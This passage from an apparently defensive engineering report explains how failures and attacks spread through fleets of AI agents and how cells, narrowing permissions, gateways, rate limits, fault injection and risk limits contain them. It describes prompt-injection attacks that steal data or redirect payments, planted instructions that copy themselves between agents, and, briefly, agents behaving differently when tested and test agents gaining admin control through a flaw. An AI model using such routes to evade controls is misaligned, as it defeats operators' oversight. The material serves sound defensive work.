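A single figure for the blast radius applies to only one response time, which often goes unstated. A curve showing the harm at each possible response time is more useful, and its shape depends on how the harm spreads. The three agents that wrote wrong addresses did so at a constant 60 an hour, so their curve is a straight line. Taking the customer database offline delayed no deliveries for the first 4 hours and 10 minutes, then delayed 360 an hour. Harm that copies itself from agent to agent grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when few unaffected agents remain.

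The cost of stopping belongs beside the curve because it changes with time too. Suppose a wrong fuel surcharge spreads among all 120 of the freight company's agents. The number affected doubles every 20 minutes at first and then grows more slowly, so that after *t* minutes it is

*120 / (1 + 119 × 2^(−t/20))*

Each agent does 30 tasks an hour, and any agent the company stops is out of action for two hours. A selective stop halts only the affected agents, while a total stop halts all 120.

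| Response time | Agents affected | Faulty tasks done by then | Tasks delayed, selective stop | Tasks delayed, total stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 2 | 14 | 120 | 7,200 |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 100 | 480 | 7,200 |
| 100 minutes | 25 | 400 | 1,500 | 7,200 |
| 140 minutes | 62 | 1,250 | 3,720 | 7,200 |
| 180 minutes | 97 | 2,870 | 5,820 | 7,200 |

Within any row, the selective stop is better, but someone has to find the affected agents first. If that takes 40 minutes, the company's choice after an hour is between an immediate total stop and a selective stop at 100 minutes. The total stop prevents 300 faulty tasks and delays 5,700 more, so it is worthwhile only if a faulty task does at least 19 times as much harm as a delayed one.

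If the company faces the same choice at 100 minutes, the ratio falls to about 4. At 140 minutes, the total stop is better even if a faulty task is no worse than a delayed one, because the selective stop would have to halt 97 of the 120 agents by the time tracing finished. A log of what each agent has read could remove most of the 40 minutes of tracing, and the selective stop would then be better at every response time in the table.

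## Limiting the reach by design

A slow response does less harm if the deployment's design already limits how far a failure can spread. An operator can divide agents into separate groups, narrow what each one may do, slow them down, release changes gradually or remove the most dangerous actions. Each of these measures costs money, slows the work or reduces how much gets finished.

### Isolated cells

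A cell is a complete copy of a service that handles its own share of the work. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments, which keep a hull breach from flooding the whole ship. AWS recommends cells to protect against software bugs, failed updates and overload.

AWS's *Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* advises dividing a service into cells along its natural divisions, for example by customer, so that cells rarely depend on one another. If the freight company divides its agents by customer, the agents that quote, book, dispatch and invoice for a given customer can share a cell. If it instead put all its booking agents in one cell and all its dispatch agents in another, nearly every booking would cross a cell boundary.

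Suppose the company splits its 120 agents into six cells of 20. Nagaraj and Lee prove that dividing a large fleet into *m* isolated cells of equal size divides the size of a large outbreak by *m*. This assumes that harm starts in one place and that each agent keeps as many links as before, all now inside its own cell.

| Arrangement | Branching ratio | Agents affected in a large outbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
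| One fleet of 120 | 1.2 | 38 |
| Six cells, each agent's links moved inside its cell | 1.2 | 6 |
| Six cells, links between cells simply cut | 0.2 | No large outbreaks |

Moving the links inside the cells doesn't make a large outbreak any less likely. It only leaves the outbreak with fewer agents to reach.

Cutting the links between cells shrinks the average outbreak much further, to about 1.2 agents. But only 19 of the 119 other agents are in an agent's cell, so if its links were random, it would lose about five out of six of them, and the work they carried would stop. The company would have to reorganise its work so that agents that depend on each other are in the same cell, and the result would fall between the last two rows.

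The formulas are also rough for cells this small. In a random network of 20 agents, the shift from small to large outbreaks is gradual, spanning branching ratios from about 0.63 to 1.37. A ratio of 1.2 is well inside that range, so some outbreaks will affect most of a cell. An outbreak is guaranteed to stay within one cell of 20 agents only if it has a single starting point and the cells share nothing.

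If six agents in six different cells read the same malicious email, the harm reaches about 53 agents, the same as with no cells. Six agents chosen at random would be in four different cells on average. Nagaraj and Lee therefore warn that an attacker who can start in every cell defeats the limit completely.

A shared service also defeats the division into cells. If all six cells install software from one package repository and agents can write to it, harm can pass from any cell to any other. The cells also share the program that sends each request to the right cell, so that program should do as little as possible. The company can't extend its cells to other organisations. Reid and colleagues stress that an operator's controls lose their reach once its agents deal with agents that others govern. If all six cells book lorries with the same carrier, an error can leave through one cell and come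 back through another.

Messages between agents need the same boundaries as credentials and files. Suppose the company moves technical links inside the cells but lets agents send text to anyone. An outbreak in one cell would affect about three agents on average, and their messages would start about one more outbreak in another cell. The harm could then spread through several cells, even though the network diagram showed six separate ones.

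Cells also take away shared spare capacity. If each of the six booking teams from the earlier example has its own cell, the other five can't cover for a team that fails, and its 100 bookings an hour have to wait. The company would also have to run six databases and six repositories. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* adds that an operator has to define and test how much work each cell can take.

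### Overlapping assignments

Shuffle sharding gives each customer a different small set of workers, and these sets overlap. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* introduces the method with the example of Route 53, which directs internet users to the right website for many large businesses.

Suppose eight booking agents serve many customers, and one customer's malformed orders crash any agent that reads them. If the agents work in four fixed pairs, a quarter of the customers lose their service. But there are 28 ways to choose 2 agents out of 8:

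*8 × 7 / 2 = 28*

If the company spreads its customers evenly over those 28 pairs, one customer in 28, or 3.6 per cent, shares both agents with the troublesome customer. Another 12 in 28 lose one of their two agents and can use the other, and 15 in 28 lose neither. AWS compares this to dealing hands of cards, where a match on several cards is much less likely than a match on one. With larger sets and more agents, complete overlap becomes very rare.

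The method needs spare capacity, because the six surviving agents each take on about 29 per cent more work. It also needs software that tries a customer's other agent when the first doesn't respond.

Shuffle sharding limits the damage from overload and crashes, but it can worsen harm that is copied from agent to agent. When all 28 pairs are in use, every agent shares some customers with every other agent. If a misled agent writes a malicious instruction into its customers' records, those records can carry it to all the others. Four fixed pairs would confine the instruction to two agents. The choice between fixed and overlapping cells therefore depends on which type of failure a company fears more.

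### Permissions that narrow with each delegation

Cells limit how many agents a failure can affect, while permissions limit what each affected agent can do. *Bounded Agents* proposes a system in which every resource, such as a document or a database, has a score from 0 to 1 for how much harm its misuse could do. Each agent has a budget, and using a resource spends part of it. The agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources that it has permission to use and can still afford:

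*permitted resources with score ≤ budget ceiling − amount already spent*

When one agent delegates work to another, a program outside both of them sets the helper's permissions. The helper gets only the resources that its parent may use and its own role requires. Its budget ceiling can't be higher than the parent's, and whatever the parent has already spent counts against it. So the helper has no resource that the parent lacked and no more budget left than the parent had. The same argument applies each time a helper delegates in turn, so delegation can't enlarge the maximal blast radius, however long the chain.

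The scores combine three judgements. By default, the number of people and systems affected counts for 40 per cent, irreversibility for 40 per cent and the sensitivity of the data for 20 per cent. *Bounded Agents* gives these illustrations:

| Resource | People and systems affected | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
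| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Email to an outside address | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Suppose a coordinating agent has a ceiling of 0.9 and permission to use all five resources. The default rule lowers the ceiling by 30 per cent at each delegation, so its helper gets 0.63. The helper can use the calendar and the team document, but not the customer's record, outside email or the database. If editing the document uses the document's full score of 0.40, the helper has 0.23 left, which is enough only for the calendar. If it then launched a helper of its own, that second helper would have a ceiling of 0.44 with 0.40 already used, and could not use any of the resources.

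The proof requires only that the scores be consistent, so it holds even when they are wrong. If someone mistakenly rates the customer's record at 0.6, the helper can open it, even though delegation hasn't enlarged the reach as the scores measure it. Protecting the record therefore depends on accurate scores. Judging how many people and systems a resource affects requires a map of what reads from it. A company that scored the freight firm's address table by looking only at the agents that write to it would miss the invoice agents, which read from it.

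The proof also covers only a single chain. If the coordinator launches ten helpers, each with its own budget of 0.63, together they could use 6.3, seven times the coordinator's ceiling. All ten should therefore share one budget.

*Bounded Agents* adds a gateway that checks every action before it takes effect. Among other things, the gateway refuses prohibited combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing someone outside the company. Each test inserted the attacker's action directly into an agent's work, so the results did not depend on a model's resistance to manipulation. Across 609 pairings of a task with an attack, 75 to 100 per cent of attempts to send data or money out succeeded without the gateway, depending on the type of task, and none succeeded with it. The gateway reduced the success rate from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for attacks that destroyed something,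 and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for those that manipulated records or bookings.

Those results depend on a complete list of prohibited combinations. In a separate test, the gateway stopped all 544 attempts at data theft, but with one pair removed from the list, 39.9 per cent succeeded. The gateway also does not track actions across sessions, so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it in the next.

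In 949 trials on ordinary tasks with an attack present, the protection reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions that the gateway had held. When nobody could approve them, the drop was 13.9 points. Without approvals, completion fell most on banking tasks, from 68.8 to 50.0 per cent. All the tests used synthetic tasks, so a company would have to measure the loss on its own work.

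Permissions that expire limit the damage when an intervention misses something. If the two helpers that the freight company's operator missed at 10:00 had held one-hour credentials, renewable only while the address agent's credential was valid, both would have stopped by 11:00, after at most 40 further wrong addresses instead of 160. The drawback is that every agent in the company then depends on the service that renews credentials. If that service fails, they all stop within an hour, including the healthy ones.

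### Rate limits and staged rollout

A rate limit caps how often an agent can do something. Together with a cap on the size of each action, it gives a simple upper bound:

*greatest loss = actions per hour × largest action × hours until someone stops it*

Suppose the freight company lets each of 24 customer-service agents give up to five refunds an hour, of up to £200 each. If stopping a fault takes three and a half hours, one faulty agent can give away £3,500. But a bad prompt template could affect all 24, and together they could give away £84,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit. A limit of £5,000 an hour for the whole group would cap the loss at £17,500. But when a storm delays hundreds of parcels, the same limit would hold up refunds that customers are owed.

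A rate limit slows the spread of harm that copies itself, but the outbreak eventually grows just as large unless someone uses the extra time to intervene. If the freight company slowed its messages so that each step took 20 minutes instead of ten, the number of newly affected agents would double every 76 minutes instead of every 38. After two hours, the number would have tripled instead of growing ninefold.

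Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting limits. A program runs in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network, and rate limits and spending caps form an outer layer. Tighter limits make an agent less capable, but they can also save work elsewhere. Their example is the coding tool Codex CLI, which can run without asking for approval at every step because its sandbox limits the damage it can do.

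In a staged rollout, the company gives a new template or model version to one cell, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. A fault that shows within an hour then affects 20 agents instead of 120. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 reached about 8.5 million computers because it had no such stages.

The right wait between updates depends on how long faults take to appear. Suppose the company updates one cell an hour and a fault takes three hours to appear. By the time it does, the company will have updated three cells, or 60 agents. If it had tested one cell for an hour and then updated the rest together, all 120 agents would have the fault. Some faults appear only under particular conditions. The template that misread 12/04 might fail visibly on 12/16, which isn't a valid date when the day comes first. A trial in which customers order only for the second half of the month could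 therefore miss the dates that the template misreads without an error.

Staging also slows down corrections. At one cell an hour, the last cell gets an urgent fix five hours after the first. For emergencies, the company could agree in advance to test a fix briefly on one cell and then release it to all the others together, accepting a greater risk that the fix itself does damage.

### Limits in finance

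Banks and stock exchanges have used similar limits for years, and their record is mixed. International banking rules generally cap a bank's exposure to any one counterparty at 25 per cent of its core capital, or 15 per cent between the largest global banks, so that the bank should survive a single default. The equivalent for an agent is a cap on how much of its work depends on one supplier. A dispatch agent that can tolerate losing a fifth of its bookings should get less than a fifth from any single booking agent.

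Such caps fail if people can ignore them. In 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when its client Archegos, an investment firm, defaulted. An outside investigation for the bank found that Archegos had persistently exceeded the bank's risk limits. Software that blocks exposure above the limit is more reliable than a warning to a manager who has reasons to keep the client.

Ring-fencing in banking is closer to a cell. Since 2019, large British banks have had to separate everyday banking for households and small firms from most of their investment banking. No large ring-fenced group has failed since then, so nobody knows how well the separation would hold. When HSBC's ring-fenced bank rescued the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, the government granted an exemption from the rules. The exemption may have been sensible, but it suggests that an AI operator under pressure will also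 want to relax the separation between cells, and should decide beforehand who may do so.

Trading halts stop a whole market after a sharp fall. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the main share index before mid-afternoon triggers a 15-minute pause, and this happened four times in March 2020. The market reopened in an orderly way each time, but nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

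China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 per cent fall and a full closure after 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the closure, which made it happen sooner. The freight company could cause a similar rush if it told customers it would stop taking bookings once the backlog reached a certain size. Customers would book early to avoid being shut out, and the backlog would reach that size sooner.

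A cap on orders before they reached the market would have limited Knight Capital's losses in 2012, even while its staff misunderstood the fault. In late July, the trading firm installed new software on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one. On 1 August, old code on that server began sending unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven, which made things worse by activating the old code there too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm had no adequate controls to stop the orders before they reached the market.

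### Holding an action before it takes effect

Nagaraj and Lee make the strongest case for such advance controls. They prove that when irreversible actions are harmful and frequent enough, only preventing them can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, no matter how much review or rollback is used.

The proof uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose an irreversible action costs at least *θ* and occurs in a share *p* of sessions, where *p* is below 1 per cent. Even if every other loss is zero, the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions is at least

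*θ × p / 0.01*

In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, *θ* is $50,000 and *p* is just under 0.6 per cent, which gives a minimum of nearly $30,000. Their simulated figure is about $148,000, because most of the irreversible transfers cost far more than $50,000. The company will accept $2,500. Since rollback can't recover the money, the company has to make nearly all such transfers impossible.

The proof concludes that review can't help because one of its premises is that review has no effect on irreversible actions. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, and state that if review blocks such an action with probability *q*, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − *q*. In their earlier simulation, review does block irreversible transfers, stopping each harmful action it examines with 90 per cent probability.

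How much review can limit losses therefore depends on its reliability. To bring $148,000 down to $2,500, it would have to stop more than 98 per cent of the irreversible transfers. That standard is demanding, but a company can test against it. Even rare failures add up at high volume. In the same simulation, review at its best still let an irreversible transfer through in about 66 of every 100,000 sessions, or about 660 sessions a year for a company that runs a million annually.

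Nagaraj and Lee also give a version of the argument for agents that run continuously. If irreversible actions occur at a constant rate Λ, the chance of at least one during a period *T* is

*1 − e^(−ΛT)*

More monitors, faster alerts and stronger powers to intervene do not change this result, because the model treats the action as instantaneous, so a monitor can detect it only once it is complete. Nagaraj and Lee note that the result weakens if the action takes time, for example because a payment needs confirmation or settles after a delay. They count building in such a step as prevention because it must be done in advance, though many engineers would call a confirmation step review. On their definition, "only prevention works" means that a control has to act between the agent's decision and its effect, which is much easier to accept than the claim that review is useless.

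A company has several ways to do that:

| Control | What it can stop | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the action | Every direct use of it | The same effect by another route |
| Automatic rules at a gateway | Actions and combinations that the rules prohibit | Permitted actions with harmful details |
| Gateway that responds to an alert | Protected actions after the alert | Anything before the alert |
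| Human approval | Harm that the approver recognises | Harm approved in a hurry |
| Fixed delay | Harm that someone notices in time | Harm that someone notices later |

The *Bounded Agents* gateway shows that the effectiveness of automatic rules depends heavily on the type of action. It stopped all 544 attempted data thefts in the test, because each needed a prohibited combination of actions. In the same benchmark, 60.4 per cent of the attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded. Many of these misused a single permitted action, such as by sending a payment to the wrong person. If irreversible transfers got through at anything like that rate, the company in Nagaraj and Lee's illustration would fall far short of the 98 per cent it needs.

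AIRLOCK's gateway held back every faulty protected action in its main tests, but only after an alert had identified the fault. It can't recover a payment sent before the alert.

People can judge details that fixed rules miss, if they have time. The freight company's agents together do 3,600 tasks an hour. If 1 per cent need approval, one person has 100 seconds for each, but that falls to ten seconds if 10 per cent do. *Bounded Agents* suggests setting the threshold so that fewer than 15 per cent of actions need approval, but at 15 per cent the company would need nine people to give each request a full minute. Huang and Zhou warn of approval fatigue, in which users click "approve" by reflex. They recommend blocking dangerous actions outright and approving low-risk ones automatically, so that people review only the rest.

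An approval should also cover one exact action. In *Bounded Agents*, an approval expires, works only once and becomes invalid if the agent changes the amount or the recipient. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a £50 refund and use it to refund £5,000.

A fixed delay has fewer drawbacks where speed matters little. If the freight company held all refunds until the next morning, staff could cancel any mistaken ones they found during the day. A delay is less useful for protecting secrets. The company can hold an outgoing email, but a delay cannot help once an agent has put a customer's details in a file that outsiders can read.

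Removing an action gives the strongest protection, in proportion to the number of agents that lose it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a shared failure, taking a dangerous action away from half the exposed agents reduces the extra irreversible harm as much as halving the chance of that action in all of them. If 40 of the freight company's agents can change customers' bank details and only 10 need to, removing the permission from the other 30 cuts the risk from those changes by three-quarters. If the last 10 lose it too, staff have to make the changes themselves, which takes five hours a week at 30 changes a week and ten minutes each.

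An agent without the permission can still ask one that has it to act for it, so the 10 agents that still have it should refuse requests that come only from other agents. The system that enforces the removal also has to be sound. OpenAI's test agents had no permission to administer the package service in June 2026, but a software flaw gave them administrator control anyway.

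## Testing the estimate and setting a limit

An estimate of the blast radius rests on assumptions that may be wrong. The freight company assumes that its dispatch agents are handling 500 bookings and that revoking a credential stops the agent that uses it. It can check such assumptions by causing small failures on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to real harm, so the first faults belong in a copy of the system.

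### Injecting faults

The copy needs the same agents, permissions and shared services as the original, but with a simulated carrier and invented customers so that tests don't book real lorries. Testers then break one thing at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey program shut down randomly chosen servers to test whether the service kept running. *MA-Mesh* (2026) adapts the idea to teams of agents. One of its tests kills an agent mid-task, others corrupt prompts or messages, and the last combines all three faults. A tool introduced in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can also drop a message or delay a model's response. It labels each injected fault in the log, so testers can separate the fault's effects from ordinary errors.

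Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran more than 29,000 tests on teams of agents, deliberately dropping, delaying or damaging messages. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80 per cent ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete records, about a fifth gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message went missing and the rest still made sense, that share rose to 76 per cent.

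The team's layout mattered far more than the model. Teams with a flat layout completed 53 per cent of tasks despite the faults, while teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy completed about 3 per cent. In matched runs, switching to the flat layout turned 19 to 27 per cent of failures into successes, compared with at most 4.5 per cent for switching the model. Most of the advantage arose when evidence was handed to the agent that makes the final check or decision. In the flat layout, that agent could often get the same evidence by another route, which helped unless the fault had reached that route too. The freight company should therefore inject faults at each type of handover and report the results separately, because an average could hide the type where faults do the most damage.

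Testers also have to confirm that each fault took effect. If a run ends before reaching the message they meant to damage, Zhou and colleagues record the fault as not applied. Counting it as a fault the team survived would make the system look sturdier than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audits a benchmark for attacks on agents and finds four types of defect that can shift the main result while the numbers still look reasonable. Nagaraj and Lee add that a system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

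Once the copy withstands testing, the company can repeat the milder tests in a small part of the live system, such as one cell during a quiet hour, with someone ready to end the test. It should inject only faults it can undo. It could stop one booking agent, for example, but shouldn't plant a malicious instruction, which may spread outside the cell. To measure how instructions spread, testers can plant a harmless one, such as a request to add a certain word to a notes field, and count the agents that follow it.

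Even if revoking a credential stops the agent in 100 out of 100 tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Rehearsing a stop that fails

A rehearsal tests people as well as software, and it is most useful when it includes an intervention that fails without the response team knowing. At the freight company, an organiser could reproduce the address agent's fault in the copy of the system. The team would revoke the agent's credential and see the agent stop, while two helpers known only to the organiser kept writing wrong addresses. The times the team took to notice the remaining errors, find the helpers and stop them could then replace the guesses in the response-time calculation.

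The organiser can also take away something the team relies on, for example by declaring that the one person who understands the database is on leave or that the carrier isn't answering its phone. Hugging Face learned during a real attack that commercial AI models wouldn't analyse its logs, which a rehearsal with realistic logs would probably have revealed. The exercise should also continue past the restart. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were back on the public internet within two days of a clean restart, so a rehearsal of that incident would have counted as a success if it had ended when the service came back.

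Planting several copies of the fault shows how complete the response is. Suppose the organiser plants ten and the team finds eight. Ten is too few for a reliable rate, but the two missed copies are worth studying. If both were in scheduled jobs, for example, the company can add a check of scheduled jobs to its procedure.

### Comparing the map with incident records

After a year or two of operation, a company can estimate the branching ratio from its own incidents as well as from its map. If recorded incidents affected 2.5 agents on average, the earlier formula for the average outbreak gives

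*β = 1 − 1 / 2.5 = 0.6*

The freight company's map and tests gave 1.2. The map may include links that rarely carry harm. Or staff may have stopped most incidents early, in which case the records, unlike the map, measure spread with working interventions. To estimate what happens when an intervention fails, the company should use only the part of each incident before anyone stepped in. Even then, the recorded average will be too high because nobody reports the smallest incidents.

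The absence of large outbreaks can be strong evidence that the ratio is lower than estimated. At a ratio of 1.2, each incident that nobody stops has about a 31 per cent chance of becoming large, so ten in a row would all stay small only about 2 per cent of the time. A company with that record has good reason to lower its estimate for failures like those ten, but not for a new kind of attack.

Caccioli describes a similar check in banking. Researchers used 2007 balance sheets to build a network of US banks and the assets they held, simulated a fall in asset values, and compared the simulated failures with the banks that actually failed between 2008 and 2011. They found that the model had some explanatory power when they counted both correct predictions and false alarms. Few companies have had enough serious agent failures to run such a check alone, but several could pool their records.

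### Working back from an unacceptable outcome

In a reverse stress test, a company starts from an outcome it can't accept and looks for whatever could cause it. British banks have to run these tests. Nagaraj and Lee consider them especially important for AI agents, because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance.

Suppose the freight company decides that 1,000 late deliveries in a day would be unacceptable. If booking and dispatch both stop, the loads at the carrier's depot last 1 hour and 40 minutes, and the thousandth late delivery comes another 1 hour and 40 minutes later. The company therefore has to look for anything that could stop both for 3 hours and 20 minutes.

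An outage at the model's supplier, a faulty update or the company's own emergency stop could cause the unacceptable outcome. In the earlier example, a total stop idles every agent for two hours. If a gradual restart kept most of them idle for another hour and a half, the stop alone would cause that outcome. For harm that travels along links, such as altered bank details, the company can trace the map backwards from the table that holds the details and list every agent, credential and person that could lead to it.

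The search should include combinations of moderate problems. Nagaraj and Lee simulated stronger attackers against a set of controls that had met all their limits. A moderate increase in everything at once (more frequent attacks, more harmful actions per attack and a wider reach) exceeded every limit by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. Making attacks on different sessions more likely to coincide exceeded none of them, because those limits applied to single sessions, whereas coincident attacks add up across the fleet. To detect that danger, a company needs a limit for the whole fleet.

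### Scoring the damage

Security tests often report only how many attacks succeeded. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark that also measures the damage each successful attack did. It attacks agents in simulated email, document, code and tool-registry systems, then compares each system before and after. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, 20 per cent of the attacks succeeded against each of two agents, but one agent did 89 times as much damage as the other by the benchmark's score.

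The Blast Radius Score covers every change that an agent made without authority. It accounts for how sensitive the affected resource was, how serious the action was, how far the effect spread and what recovery would cost. The score weights these factors, so a score 89 times as high doesn't mean that 89 times as much money or as many records were affected. The ratio could also depend on very few attacks. If each agent faced all 80 scenarios, 16 attacks succeeded against each. If all 16 scored 1, the total would be 16, and replacing one with a success that scored 1,409 would make the total 89 times as large.

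The score leaves out honest mistakes that an agent makes within its permissions, such as the address agent's. It also leaves out the chance of an attack and the harm to everyone who waits while an operator stops the attacked agent. The designers have specified tests for calendars, customer databases and file systems but haven't yet built them.

Even so, the comparison is an improvement on a success rate, which can't distinguish an agent that drafts a bad email from one that deletes a code repository. It can also help assess a control. The paper's protective system, BlastGuard, reduced the damage while keeping 87.5 per cent of the agents' usefulness on harmless tasks. A company can use the method without the score by comparing its systems before and after each test and recording each type of damage separately.

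### What the banking models missed in 2008

Economists had been simulating contagion between banks for about ten years when the 2008 crisis tested their models. A review from August 2007, *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, had judged a chain of defaults unlikely but possible. After the crisis, *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reached the same conclusion about defaults, but also found that the models had not predicted the crisis and, as far as Upper knew, had played no significant role in policy during it.

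In the worst cases simulated for Germany and the Netherlands, one failure brought down banks with about three-quarters of the country's banking assets, but neither case could happen. The Dutch simulation treated the rest of Europe's banking system as a single bank that failed, and the German one ignored guarantees that would have limited the damage to 15 per cent. A company that finds an alarming result in its own simulation should check that the starting failure is possible.

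The models may have been right about direct losses. No major institution failed because of its direct exposure to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, although massive government support may be part of the reason. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, show why chains of defaults usually add little. They compare the expected losses in a network of banks with the losses if the banks had no links, and prove for a wide range of shocks that the ratio is at most

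*1 + δ / (1 − f)*

Here δ is the highest chance that a shock wipes out any one bank's capital, and *f* is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other financial institutions. For European banks, *f* was 43 per cent. If δ is 1 per cent, the links between banks add at most 1.75 per cent to expected losses, whatever their pattern.

The bound is small because banks owe much of their debt to depositors and others outside the network, where the chain of losses ends. Agents often owe less of their work to anyone outside the network. The freight company's booking agents owe all their work to other agents, so *f* is 100 per cent and the formula gives no bound. The reassuring result for banks therefore doesn't apply to such a deployment.

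In 2008, most of the damage spread in ways that the simulations didn't include. Losses on Lehman's debt set off a run on large money market funds. Institutions became reluctant to lend or pay because they didn't know who was about to fail. Firms that needed cash sold assets in a hurry, which lowered prices for everyone else. Debts also lost market value when borrowers looked weaker, even if they didn't default. According to figures from international banking regulators that Glasserman and Young cite, such markdowns caused about two-thirds of the losses from counterparties' credit risk, and defaults caused only about a third.

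A Swiss simulation in Upper's review shows that the estimated damage can depend heavily on which route of contagion is measured. In the simulation, all banks called in their loans to one another at once. Banks with almost 90 per cent of the system's assets ran out of cash, but banks with just under 5 per cent became insolvent. Counting only insolvencies would have made the problem look minor.

Upper blames two habits for the models' limited use. Most simulations began with the failure of a single bank, although most crises begin with a shock to many, and the simulated banks didn't react as trouble approached. Estimates for AI deployments can repeat both mistakes by starting every simulation from one agent and assuming everyone else carries on as usual. The closest equivalent to the lending freeze of 2008 is an operator pausing every agent because it doesn't know which ones are affected, or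 a partner cutting the company off for the same reason.

The models were better at identifying dangerous banks than at predicting the size of a crisis. In Upper's work on German data, some banks appeared as potential sources of contagion however the model was specified. The freight company can run the same check by varying the transmission probabilities and the rules for spread in its simulation. If the same coordinators cause the large outbreaks every time, the company can act on those coordinators even though the number of affected agents is uncertain.

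### Averages that should not be multiplied

To decide whether a deployment is acceptable, a company needs a figure that it can compare with a limit. The usual starting point is expected harm, or probability × severity × blast radius, which comes out too low if someone multiplies the average of each factor. Suppose 3 per cent of an agent's sessions involve an attack:

| Sessions | Chance of a harmful action | Loss per record | Records affected | Expected loss |
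| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (97%) | 2% | £50 | 10 | £10 |
| Under attack (3%) | 20% | £100 | 40 | £800 |
| Average | 2.54% | £51.50 | 10.9 | £33.70 |

Multiplying the three averages gives about £14, less than half the true expected loss of £33.70, because all three factors are high in the same sessions. Calculating the harm for each set of conditions and then averaging the results avoids this error. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks dominated the worst cases even more, making up 3 per cent of all sessions but 98 per cent of the costliest 1 per cent.

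Longer runs without review also raise the expected harm. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per step, going from 200 steps to 400 raises the chance of at least one harmful step from 18 to 33 per cent, but it doubles the expected number of harmful steps from 0.2 to 0.4. If each harmful step does separate damage, the expected harm doubles too. A company that limits only the chance of any harm will therefore be too lenient towards long runs without review.

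### Choosing a limit

An average is a poor basis for a limit because it can hide a rare disaster. Many companies use a percentile instead, and accept a deployment if, say, 99 per cent of incidents cost less than a set amount. This limit ignores how bad the remaining 1 per cent are. If 990 of 1,000 simulated incidents cost £2,000 and ten cost £100,000, the 99th percentile is £2,000, but the expected shortfall, the average of the worst ten, is £100,000.

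Nagaraj and Lee's simulation shows how choosing between a percentile and the expected shortfall can reverse a decision. With no controls, the 99th percentile of the financial loss per session was about $17,000 and the expected shortfall was about $166,000. As they strengthened review and rollback together, the percentile fell below their limit of $2,500, but the expected shortfall stayed above it because some irreversible transfers still got through.

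Percentile limits also fail when a company approves agents one at a time. Suppose two independent agents each have a 0.9 per cent chance per year of losing £100,000. Each has a 99th percentile loss of zero, but together they have a 1.8 per cent chance of at least one such loss, so the pair's 99th percentile loss is £100,000. Expected shortfall is a better warning because it is £90,000 for each agent alone, and the pair's expected shortfall can never exceed the sum of the two.

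Irreversible harm needs a separate limit, or a company could offset more leaks with fewer refunds. This limit should be set as a number of events per year across the whole company. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a limit of one irreversible event per 1,000 sessions would permit 1,000 events at a company that runs a million sessions a year.

Suppose the freight company will accept one irreversible payment to the wrong account every 20 years. Its agents do 3,600 tasks an hour, or 7.2 million in a year of 250 eight-hour days. If any task could cause such a payment, the chance per task would have to be below one in 144 million. Testers would need more than 400 million tasks without a failure to show that with 95 per cent confidence.

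If only the 30 weekly changes to bank details could cause it, the chance per change could be as high as one in 31,200. Showing this would still take about 94,000 faultless test changes, or 60 years of normal work. Adding an independent check makes the test practical. If agents get fewer than one change in 312 wrong and the check misses fewer than one error in 100, together they meet the ceiling. About 940 faultless changes and 300 caught errors would support those two figures. But if the check runs on the same model as the agents, the company can't multiply the two rates.

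### What the rules require

The closest legal equivalent to such a limit is the impact tolerance that British regulators require banks and insurers to set for each service they identify as important. It is the most disruption a firm can allow, expressed partly as a length of time. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. Firms must assume that something has failed and work out how far the disruption would go, which suits a failed intervention well. But the tolerances concern services that stop or degrade, so an agent that leaks data while working normally might not breach one.

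The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms must test the systems behind their critical functions every year, and those that authorities select must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. Firms must also keep a register of their technology suppliers and assess the risk of depending too heavily on one of them. If a bank's agents all run on one supplier's model, that assessment should cover their shared dependence on that model.

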